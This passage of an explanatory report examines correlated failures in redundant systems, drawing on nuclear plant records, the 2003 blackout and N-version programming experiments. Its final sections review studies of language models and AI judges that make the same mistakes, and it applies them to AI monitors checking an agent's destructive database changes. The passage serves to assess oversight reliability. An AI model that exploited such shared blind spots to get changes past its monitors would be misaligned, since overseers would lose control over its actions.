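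AWS wrote this account itself. It gives no failure rates, so an analyst can use it to decide which links to draw but not to quantify them.

### Dynamic trees, Markov models and simulation

According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s to combine the look of a fault tree with the abilities of a Markov model. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. In a dynamic fault tree, a priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a set order, so it can represent the case of the backup monitor and its switch. A spare gate represents parts that stand idle until another part needs replacing.

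A Markov model can also account for how long a failure lasts. Suppose each monitor copy fails once in 1,000 hours on average and takes an hour to repair, which matches the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000. The three copies together have about three failures per 1,000 hours, and each failure starts an overload. If the overload ended with the repair, monitoring would be down for about 3 hours in 1,000. But the overload continues after the repair. If engineers need four hours to end it, which is the low end of the most common range in the survey, monitoring is down for about 12 hours in 1,000. The corrected static figure was still four times too low because it counted only the time when a copy was broken.

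A fault-tree model needs many more states when it tracks the order of failures. Ten components that can each be working or failed have 1,024 combinations, but about 9.9 million if the order in which they fail also matters. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) explains that analysts cope by confining the dynamic parts of the model to small modules, which must be independent of the rest. This requirement brings back the assumption of independence that the analysts were trying to avoid.

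Markov analysis also limits the choice of failure rates. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) restricts the parts of a dynamic tree to exponential failure distributions, under which a working part's chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on its age. A monitor that slows as its queue grows does not fit this assumption unless the model has separate states for different queue lengths.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) build a model with metastable states. It tracks how many requests are in the system and how many are waiting to be retried. One of their simulated servers can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5, with a nine-second time-out and three retries. After a 200-second spike, its queue stays full for at least another 600 seconds. This never happens in the same queue without retries, which drains if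 requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them and grows otherwise. The model's predictions can differ substantially from the simulation, so Alvaro and colleagues adjust its rates using short simulation runs.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) estimate how long each approach takes. The mathematical model takes seconds and a simulation takes minutes. An emulation, which runs dummy services on real cloud equipment, takes hours, and a stress test of the real system takes hours or more. They therefore use the faster models to choose a few settings for the slower tests. They have simulated up to three dependent services at once, far fewer than were involved in the AWS outage.

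In one of their simulations, a setting as minor as the queue limit determines whether a server recovers from a surge. The server can handle 10 requests a second and receives only 5, with a five-second time-out and up to five retries. After a ten-minute surge, it gets stuck with a queue limit of 150 requests but recovers with a limit of 35. The longer queue, though it seems the more generous design, causes the failure because it takes 15 seconds to clear when full, by which time the senders have given up. The shorter one clears in 3.5 seconds.

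All these models contain only the queues, time-outs and dependencies that somebody has put in them. If nobody knows that the health checker can run before a server's network settings arrive, a simulation will not include the problem.

### How far better discovery would help

Defenders of static fault trees can argue that the main problem is discovering such failures. An analyst who knows about the time-outs can replace the gate that requires two failed monitor copies with an OR gate, and the tree then gives 3 in 1,000. More elaborate methods would have needed the same knowledge.

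The AWS outage supports much of this argument. Isaacs and colleagues, several of them AWS staff, had published work on predicting metastable failures five months earlier, citing outages at OpenAI and AWS as recent examples. DynamoDB had already had a metastable failure in September 2015, according to the survey, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how that outage affected other services in its US-East region. So the company understood the general pattern but still had no recovery procedure for its lease manager. It has since promised to add tests of the lease manager's recovery to its existing scale tests.

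These failures are also unusually hard to find because every component may be working as intended. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace them to loops between components that are each stable alone. Each component responds to a shock in a way that helps itself but disturbs another. Resending an unanswered check is good practice, so an analyst listing the ways components can fail has no reason to include it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also criticise the usual focus on overload, since they found a loop at a gaming company that instead made the number of active servers swing up and down. For AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, identify the mapping of dependencies between layers, from hardware up to the agent's decisions, as an open research problem.

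The argument is weaker when the effect depends on load, because knowing that a loop exists is then not enough to choose the right gate. In the monitor example, suppose one copy fails and time-outs begin:

| Checks arriving each second | If every check is sent twice | Two copies (capacity 80) | After repair (capacity 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70 | Cope | Cope |
| 50 | 100 | Overloaded | Recover |
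| 70 | 140 | Overloaded | Stay overloaded |

The limit for recovery after repair is 60 checks a second, the full capacity divided by the number of times each check may be sent. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. An analyst can still include this limit in a static tree by adding "load is high" as a basic event. If 70 checks a second arrive for eight hours a day and 35 for the rest, a single failure leads to a lasting overload about a third of the time, so the probability falls from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

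That calculation works only while the limit stays fixed. If an engineer raises the number of retries from one to three, the limit drops from 60 to 30, although no part has become less reliable. Similarly, if traffic grows from 55 to 65 checks a second, a tree that was correct when the analyst drew it becomes wrong. Load and failure may also be linked, for example if agents whose checks go unanswered propose other actions that also need checking. Multiplying the two probabilities would then repeat the original mistake of treating linked events as independent.

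The severity and length of the trigger also matter. Huang and colleagues ran a database with three copies, which handled about 6,200 successful requests a second with a three-second time-out and up to four retries. They then briefly cut the main copy's processing power.

| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Collapsed |
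| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the collapse, attempted requests rose to around 20,000 a second while successful ones fell by about 90%, and the database had not recovered when the test ended. Huang and colleagues show only one run for each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference in outcome between the 9- and 10-second slowdowns. Even so, "the database slows down" would be a poor basic event, because nearly identical slowdowns had opposite results. The analyst would need to know how often each combination of severity, length and load occurs, and which combinations lead to collapse. A static tree can include the result as a single number, but that number has to come from a queue model, a simulation or a trial in which engineers deliberately slow the system.

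Farahbakhsh and colleagues try to reduce the need to discover individual feedback loops. They prove that a redesigned system will recover from a class of shocks, whichever loop those shocks set off. In their retry example, the only change required is that the server handle new requests before repeated ones. They also designed a replacement for the gaming company's server manager and proved that it would recover, without relying on knowledge of the particular fault. The proof covers only the components in the model and the shocks its designers chose to consider, so the designers still have to know which parts interact.

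## The record from nuclear plants and a power grid

Operating records can reveal links that nobody thought to model. In nuclear power, these records led engineers to start counting shared failures, and one fire did much to show why they needed to.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the seal around some cables. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) calls the fire the most serious accident at a commercial light-water reactor (one cooled by ordinary water) in the United States up to that time. The fire disabled several supposedly independent safety systems and their backups because their cables ran too close together.

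A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the operators had to keep replacing the water that boiled away and hold the pressure down by releasing steam through relief valves. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed about five and a half hours later. Those four ran on compressed air from a single tank, and the operators had opened them so often that the tank ran out. By then the only source of water left was a pump meant for driving the control rods, which was too small to keep up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

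The cables and the air tank were both shared resources. The fire damaged the cables directly, whereas the tank ran out because of how the operators had to use the remaining equipment. An analyst who had drawn the cable routes correctly could still have missed the tank.

Regulators knew before the 1975 Browns Ferry fire that fire could disable backup equipment. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) cites a February 1971 rule that required designers to place safety equipment to minimise the effects of fire, and February 1974 guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems. Browns Ferry was an older design, with a construction permit from 1966. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) warns that much of what seemed obvious after the fire had not been evident when regulators licensed the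 plant. But the builders had also broken the plant's own requirements for separating cables, which were meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling redundant systems. A fault tree based on the plans could therefore have described the design correctly but missed this hazard in the plant as built.

The staff made mistakes, such as waiting too long to use water on the fire, but Lewis and colleagues credit the staff's improvisation with saving the reactor. They doubt that anyone can quantify this ability to adapt, and a calculation that leaves it out may overstate the risk.

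How close the reactor came to melting is hard to say. A US government risk study published later that year put the chance of a meltdown, once the fire had started, at about 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues declined to judge that figure because they distrusted calculations of this kind. For example, the study used an exponential formula to estimate when the last four valves might have failed, with the observed 5.5 hours as the average:

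P(failure within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/5.5)

This gives a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner than they did, at a time when the reactor was hotter and boiling off water faster. The formula suits parts that fail at random moments, but these valves stopped because their shared tank was empty. A reader checking the tree's gates would not have found this coupling, because it was hidden inside a probability.

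### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The 1 in 300 came from an appendix to the *Reactor Safety Study* (also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report), a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from event trees and fault trees. Despite Browns Ferry, fire does not stand out in the study as an important initiator of accidents. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven people to review the study, with H. W. Lewis as chair. They included past critics and defenders of the study, and people who had not been involved.

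The reviewers could not tell whether the study's overall probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Its inadequate treatment of common-cause failure probably lowered the figure, while its cautious regulatory assumptions and its failure to allow for human improvisation raised it. The reviewers were certain that the error bands, the ranges given around the estimates, were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Their review is therefore good evidence that the study was overconfident, but not that reactors were more dangerous than the study estimated.

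A calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, shows how arbitrary the treatment of shared causes could be. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when one rod alone fails about 1 time in 10,000. Its team calculated two figures:

- Low, if the rods fail independently: (1/10,000)³, or 1 in a trillion
- High, if all the rods fail on 1% of the occasions when one does: 1/100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million

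They then multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the low figure absurd and saw no reason to treat the two as equally far from the truth. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. In terms of the beta factor, the study's result is equivalent to assuming that 1 rod failure in 100,000 also disables both neighbours. The high figure assumes 1 in 100 and, according to the study, had some experimental support. Averaging it in this way with the low figure, which assumes full independence, made the result a thousand times lower.

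Experience soon gave a different picture of the whole emergency shutdown system. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, engineers found the system inoperable. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If plants test the system every month, a failure goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action when needed is

1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

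or about 6 in 100,000. That is four to five times the study's estimate. One event is a weak basis for any rate, but at least it comes from a real system, with whatever couplings that system had.

The study's team also looked for shared causes only in event trees that ordinary analysis had already marked as likely enough to matter. This screening could miss accident sequences that looked negligible only because the analyst had treated their failures as independent. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that the study's treatment of common causes was complete, or that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

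They considered it "conceptually impossible" for a tree to be complete in a mathematical sense, so they asked only that analysts show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. For common-cause failures, they recommended working from a list of events that could start them: fire, earthquake, violence, explosion, major electrical failure, human error, flood and storm. If a plant could withstand each of these, much of the argument about how to model common causes would become irrelevant.

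This approach works best for physical hazards. An engineer can work out what a fire in a particular room would destroy, but "human error" covers too many different events to analyze this way. For an AI deployment, a similar list could include cloud outages and expired credentials, but listing every kind of request that two monitors might both misclassify would be much harder.

Despite these criticisms, the reviewers judged the method sound. They argued that a fault tree is just a way of applying logic, so the errors lay in the data, statistics and modelling. They wanted the NRC to use the method more widely where there were enough data, and to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single number where there were not. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote, doubting that anyone could carry out the method well enough to give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was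 far below the limit set by experience, which was then several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown. Six months after the review, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One accident cannot settle whether he was right, but it shows why he hesitated to claim much more than the operating record could support.

### How the US database counts shared failures

Lewis and colleagues complained that people had spent too much time arguing over whether Browns Ferry was a near miss and too little using it to help quantify things like common-cause failure. The database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC helps quantify common-cause failure across US plants. According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, analysts search the event reports that plants send to the regulator and the equipment failure reports they send to industry databases.

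Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give the four conditions for a common-cause event:

- Two or more parts fail or deteriorate in the same system at the same plant.
- The failures occur close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
- They have one shared cause, and something links the parts so that the same cause can affect them all.
- Equipment outside the parts' defined boundaries did not cause the failures.

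Much of what happened at Browns Ferry would not fit these rules, because the fire crossed from one system to another. The last condition also excludes failures like the login outage in the database example. The database therefore covers only the remaining couplings within groups of similar parts, not every way a plant's systems depend on each other.

For each event, analysts record a cause and a coupling factor. The cause explains why a part failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed with it. If a technician sets two pumps wrongly, for instance, the error is the cause and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor. In the records from 1997 to 2020, design was the most common coupling factor, followed by maintenance and then the environment.

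The analysts must also decide how much each event counts, because parts may be worn but still working, or may fail weeks apart, and the shared cause may be uncertain. One event in which three parts deteriorated might enter the calculation as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. These weights let the analysts learn from partial failures, which are much more common than complete ones, but the final numbers then depend on judgement.

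### What the counts give for pumps, generators and screens

Analysts use these weighted events to estimate alpha factors, the shares of failure events in which one part, two parts or more fail. Plants rely on emergency diesel generators, for example, when outside power is lost. For 2006 to 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt count about 153.4 independent failures of these generators to start and one common-cause event, so the raw common-cause share is 1 in 154.4, or 0.0065.

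Because one event is so little to go on, they combine it with a starting estimate, or prior, based on many kinds of equipment. For a pair of parts, the prior carries the weight of 22.4 single failures and 0.47 double failures. Adding it gives

α₂ = (1 + 0.47) / (153.4 + 1 + 22.4 + 0.47) ≈ 0.0083

When at least one of two generators fails to start, both fail about 0.8% of the time. The 90% range is about 0.09% to 2.2%, a more than 20-fold difference.

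The table compares this value with two others from the same update. The last column applies each value to the database example, as if it were the beta factor for the monitor and the permission service. α₂ can fairly be read as a beta factor when the parts are tested in turn.

| Equipment and failure | Share of failure events that disable both parts of a pair | Destructive changes per million tasks, if the two checks were coupled as strongly |
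|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0% | 0.10 |
| Emergency diesel generators fail to start | 0.8% | 0.18 |
| Motor-driven pumps fail to start | 1.1% | 0.21 |
| Travelling screens clog in extreme conditions | 15% | 1.6 |

Travelling screens are moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Their high value is easy to understand, because debris from a storm reaches neighbouring screens at the same time. A company would get an answer almost nine times higher if it compared its checks to screens rather than to generators. The nuclear record doesn't show which comparison is better, or whether either is any good, but it does show that coupling can be strong when parts all face the same difficult input.

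A mistake in the first version of the 2020 update shows how sensitive the estimates are to what analysts count. For one type of steam-driven pump, the calculation included reactors that have only one such pump and so cannot lose two to a shared cause. Their single failures made double failures look rarer. After Ma and Kvarfordt removed these reactors, only five remained, with no recorded failures to start of any kind. The estimated share of double failures rose from 0.6% to 2.1%, which is the prior, though a reader who saw only that number could easily take it for a measurement of those pumps.

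Failures of larger groups are even harder to estimate. Under the rules for applying data to groups of four, the one generator event counts as a quarter of a double failure, half a triple failure and a quarter of a quadruple failure. By the resulting estimate, about 0.12% of failure events would disable all four generators, but the top of the 90% range is about 1,200 times the bottom. The estimate rests mainly on assumptions about how failures spread, because the record contains almost nothing to check it against.

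New events have also continued to become rarer since 1997. In the next table, an event is complete if every part of the group failed fully, at about the same time and from a clearly shared cause.

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

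This probably means the plants have become safer, although the lower counts could also reflect less complete reporting. A safer industry produces less evidence about the failures that remain, and analysts can't learn much about any particular type of pump or valve from the two complete events recorded from 2017 to 2020.

Even with these weaknesses, the record is much better than a guess. It consists of real failures and, unlike a collection of famous accidents, includes counts of single failures as well as double ones. It also shows that independence is not a safe default assumption, because even the well-separated generators in the table have an estimated share above zero.

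### Estimates for each cause

An average over all causes can mislead when the cause of a failure is known. If a generator fails because a technician used the wrong part, the NRC may want to know how likely the same mistake was to disable the generator paired with it. Including storms and design errors in that estimate would not help, and the nuclear industry has objected to the practice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe separate estimates for five groups of causes: component faults, design, environment, human action and everything else.

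When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of events across all causes disable both pumps. The share is 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human causes and 3.5% for environmental causes. These three of the five cause groups can all be above the average because most failures may belong to the other two. Across all types of equipment, the starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general estimate, while those for component faults are about half of it. This makes sense because a hot room affects every pump in it, while a worn bearing usually affects only one.

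Ma and colleagues do not recommend that the NRC adopt these estimates for now. The five groups often match poorly with the shortcomings inspectors investigate, and each group combines evidence from very different equipment. Ma and colleagues prefer a separate prior for each type of component, though these also differ widely. Compared with the general prior, those for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower, and those for strainers, which filter debris, are two to three times as high.

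Industry critics Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) go further, objecting in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that the database allows only one cause for each failure. They discuss a pump that failed because maintenance workers had not sealed its control cabinet properly and moisture from a steam leak got in. An analyst could reasonably blame the environment or the workers, and the choice determines which estimate the event raises.

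The coding is not always consistent either. In one case, the record of the common-cause event lists a construction error as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures list inadequate procedures. The "unknown" code covers about 438 independent failures but only two common-cause events. This makes unknown causes look unusually unlikely to affect several parts, but Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts investigate double failures more carefully. The same could happen at an AI company that traces every serious incident to its source but closes minor ones without an explanation.

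They also argue that these estimates should exclude storms and similar events. Extreme conditions caused 21 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, compared with about 64 independent failures, and produced a double-failure share of 22%, roughly ten times the general prior. But these failures do not occur at random times. The storm that clogs the screens may also force the reactor to shut down, so an analyst should draw the storm as the start of the accident and the clogged screens as its result. Two of the three critics work for the reactor supplier Westinghouse and the third for EPRI, an electricity research institute, and removing these events would lower the estimates. Their argument is still persuasive, provided that analysts add the storms to the fault trees.

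Wishart and colleagues would treat an estimate as undetermined if its error factor, a standard measure of the spread around an estimate, is more than 20. About a quarter of the cause-based estimates exceed that threshold, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Estimates for each cause are more useful, but dividing a small record by cause often leaves too few events to make them meaningful.

Most of these records concern pumps, valves and other hardware. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether plant experience could also provide estimates for digital control systems, and that work was still unfinished in July 2026. Ma and colleagues separate two problems that people often confuse: redundant copies of a control program failing together, and one digital system failing and disabling the various equipment it controls. They recommend representing the dependencies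 in the second case explicitly in the risk model, because an alpha factor from old hardware would not describe them.

### The blackout of August 2003

A failure of redundant software contributed to the power cut of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the power cut and published its final report in April 2004.

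The trouble began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on a computer program to warn them of problems on the grid. Shortly after 2:14 PM the alarm program stalled. It gave no sign that it had stopped, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 2:41 PM the main server running the program failed, and a backup server automatically took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

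An AND gate over the two servers would have missed this failure because the takeover carried the problem from one to the other. A spare server protects against broken hardware but does little against a fault in the work it receives.

High-voltage lines began to fail soon after 3 PM, when they sagged into trees that had grown too tall. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. Other grid operators phoned to warn FirstEnergy, but its staff did not recognise how serious the situation was until they could no longer control it. Shortly after 4 PM, the failures spread across the region within minutes.

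The alarm failure left people less time to reduce the load, but it did not bring down any of the lines. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to keep trees away from the lines and for not understanding the weaknesses of its own system. The staff at Browns Ferry knew they were in trouble and could improvise, whereas the operators in Ohio received no warning and did not know that their alarm had failed.

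At least one failure that afternoon had a separate cause. The regional coordinator, which was responsible for monitoring the wider grid, also lacked a working analysis tool for much of the time, because someone had forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on after fixing an unrelated problem. Two layers of monitoring therefore failed together by coincidence. Investigators who assume that all simultaneous failures are coupled will sometimes be wrong, and one accident isn't enough to estimate how often.

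The blackout is closer to an AI deployment than a failed pump is, because it involved software, a monitor and people who trusted the monitor. But it is one event, and there is no count of the times when an alarm program stalled and nothing else went wrong. An analyst can use it to add an easily overlooked basic event, in which the monitor has stopped but still appears to be working. FirstEnergy had no routine check through which its operators would have learned that the alarms had stopped. When its computer staff restarted the servers, they did not confirm with the control room that the alarms were working again.

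## Experiments on whether redundant programs and AI monitors fail together

Experiments avoid the gaps in accident records because researchers can run every program on the same inputs and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance. Researchers have made this comparison for programs written by students, programs written by AI agents, and language models' answers to test questions. Few published studies count joint failures among AI monitors.

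### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming takes a majority vote among separately written programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

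Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 random tests before it entered their experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times.

To test for independence, they used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often at least two should fail on the same input:

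P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, about 127 joint failures would be expected in a million tests. The programs produced 1,255, about ten times as many. That is roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Three or more programs would be expected to fail together on less than one input in the million, but they did so on 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

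Separating the teams by 3,000 miles did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the programs used. However, many of the joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs that were triggered by the same difficult input, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A reviewer who compared two programs line by line for identical bugs would not have found these couplings.

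The results can also be expressed as a beta factor, here the share of one program's failures in which the other program failed on the same input. Averaged over all pairs, it was about 1.8%, compared with about 0.05% if the programs had failed independently. The 1.8% is not far from the nuclear industry's beta factor of 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start.

### The critics, and the case for voting

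Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students working casually on a small task and that 200 tests were too few. They also said their own study, which used a stricter process, had found hardly any identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, not joint failures, and had published no test of independence. A NASA-led group, which developed 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

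The UCLA study gives some reason to worry that testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. Its team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Tests after acceptance revealed five more faults, including one identical pair, but five faults are too few to prove the pattern.

The objection about size is fair, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. But the critics had no measurements showing that larger programs, or programs written by professionals, would fail independently.

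In 1997 Hatton accepted that the failures were linked but argued that three ordinary programs with a majority vote can be more reliable than one program that has received all the effort, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. The 1986 data partly support him. A single program failed about 698 times in a million on average, and three programs with majority voting failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. Voting was therefore well worth having, but an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have overstated its benefit by a factor of more than thirty.

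Hatton also expected voting to help more as the programs got better. Littlewood and colleagues simulated better development by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set. The improvement from voting fell to 7-fold after they removed four programs, then rose to 47-fold after they had removed nine. The NASA experiment tested programs under six conditions, and voting helped least, only twofold, where single programs were most reliable. The gain on one project is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on another.

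In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that redundant programs fail independently in life-critical software, because the required failure rates are so low that nobody could run enough tests. An AI monitor that misses 1 destructive change in 100 has a failure rate far too high for this limit to apply.

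### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 models, running in one of five agent systems, wrote a program in each of three languages, which gave 69 programs. Forty-eight passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
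|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The AI programs had fewer joint failures than the 1986 programs, but each one tended to involve more of the programs. The average joint failure defeated about 31% of all possible trios in 2026, up from about 3% in 1986, so voting reduced failures only threefold. The failures also overlapped across programming languages and agent systems.

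Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, partly because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Some of those trios may never have failed because two of their members never failed on their own, in which case voting among diverse programs did not make them reliable.

The researchers who ran the experiment with AI agents trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their 1986 experiment came from ambiguity in the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. Both conclusions may be right, because Knight and Leveson's students could email questions about the requirements, while the agents received the specification, some examples and a short instruction. In an AI deployment, the equivalent might be a written policy, given to both the agent and the monitor, on which changes are allowed.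 If the policy is unclear about test copies, using different models for the agent and the monitor may not do much to stop them from making the same mistake.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Most tests of language models compare their answers rather than the programs they write. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They compared this rate with the rate expected from random choice among the wrong options, and estimated how it changed with the models' characteristics.

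| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

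Buying models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. The greater overlap among accurate models is awkward for developers, who will usually want the most accurate monitor available. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this effect, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A company that paired them because their names and vendors differed could have gained almost no protection.

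In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Their errors, measured against human ratings, correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. These ratings are partly subjective, so the correlated "errors" may just mean that the models agree with each other more than with the human raters.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is in each option:

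κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure adjusts for accuracy because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate groups still made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

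### How much agreement is chance?

Both studies assume that an independent model would spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. But a well-written exam has tempting wrong answers, so even two unrelated students would tend to make the same mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

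*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Even two sensible forecasters would show some correlation, because if both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have the same large error. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten sets of questions, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. They estimated the overlap expected by chance from the pair's error rates and the tendency of the other 36 models to agree on the same wrong answer to each question.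 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the overlap averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17 for different groups of pairs.

The correction makes sense for comparing one pair of models with another. It is less suitable for a safety case because it treats errors that every model tends to make as chance agreement. If every available model misreads the same kind of database label, adding a second monitor doesn't help, no matter how common that agreement is among language models.

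Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail separately. Choosing models whose open-ended answers differed in meaning had almost no effect, since the overlap was 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. Comparing answers with file compression worked better. If a compression program saves little space by storing two models' answers together, the answers share few patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, the overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The association was in the same direction on all ten question sets but was statistically clear on only four. The effect is modest, but a developer could use this method without access to either model's internals.

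### When one model checks another

A model that grades another model's answers is closer to a monitor. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

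In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer or family. The likely mechanism, as they describe it, is that a judge relying on its own answer will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

In the database example, the fault tree should use the monitor's miss rate on the destructive changes that this particular agent proposes. If the agent proposes a deletion because it has mistaken the live database for a test copy, a monitor that reasons in much the same way is more likely to accept it. A company that tests the monitor on examples written by its staff may not discover this.

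A reasonable counterargument, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work, is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A monitor that only has to detect that a command deletes customer records may catch mistakes it would have made if it had done the task itself.

### From test answers to a joint miss rate

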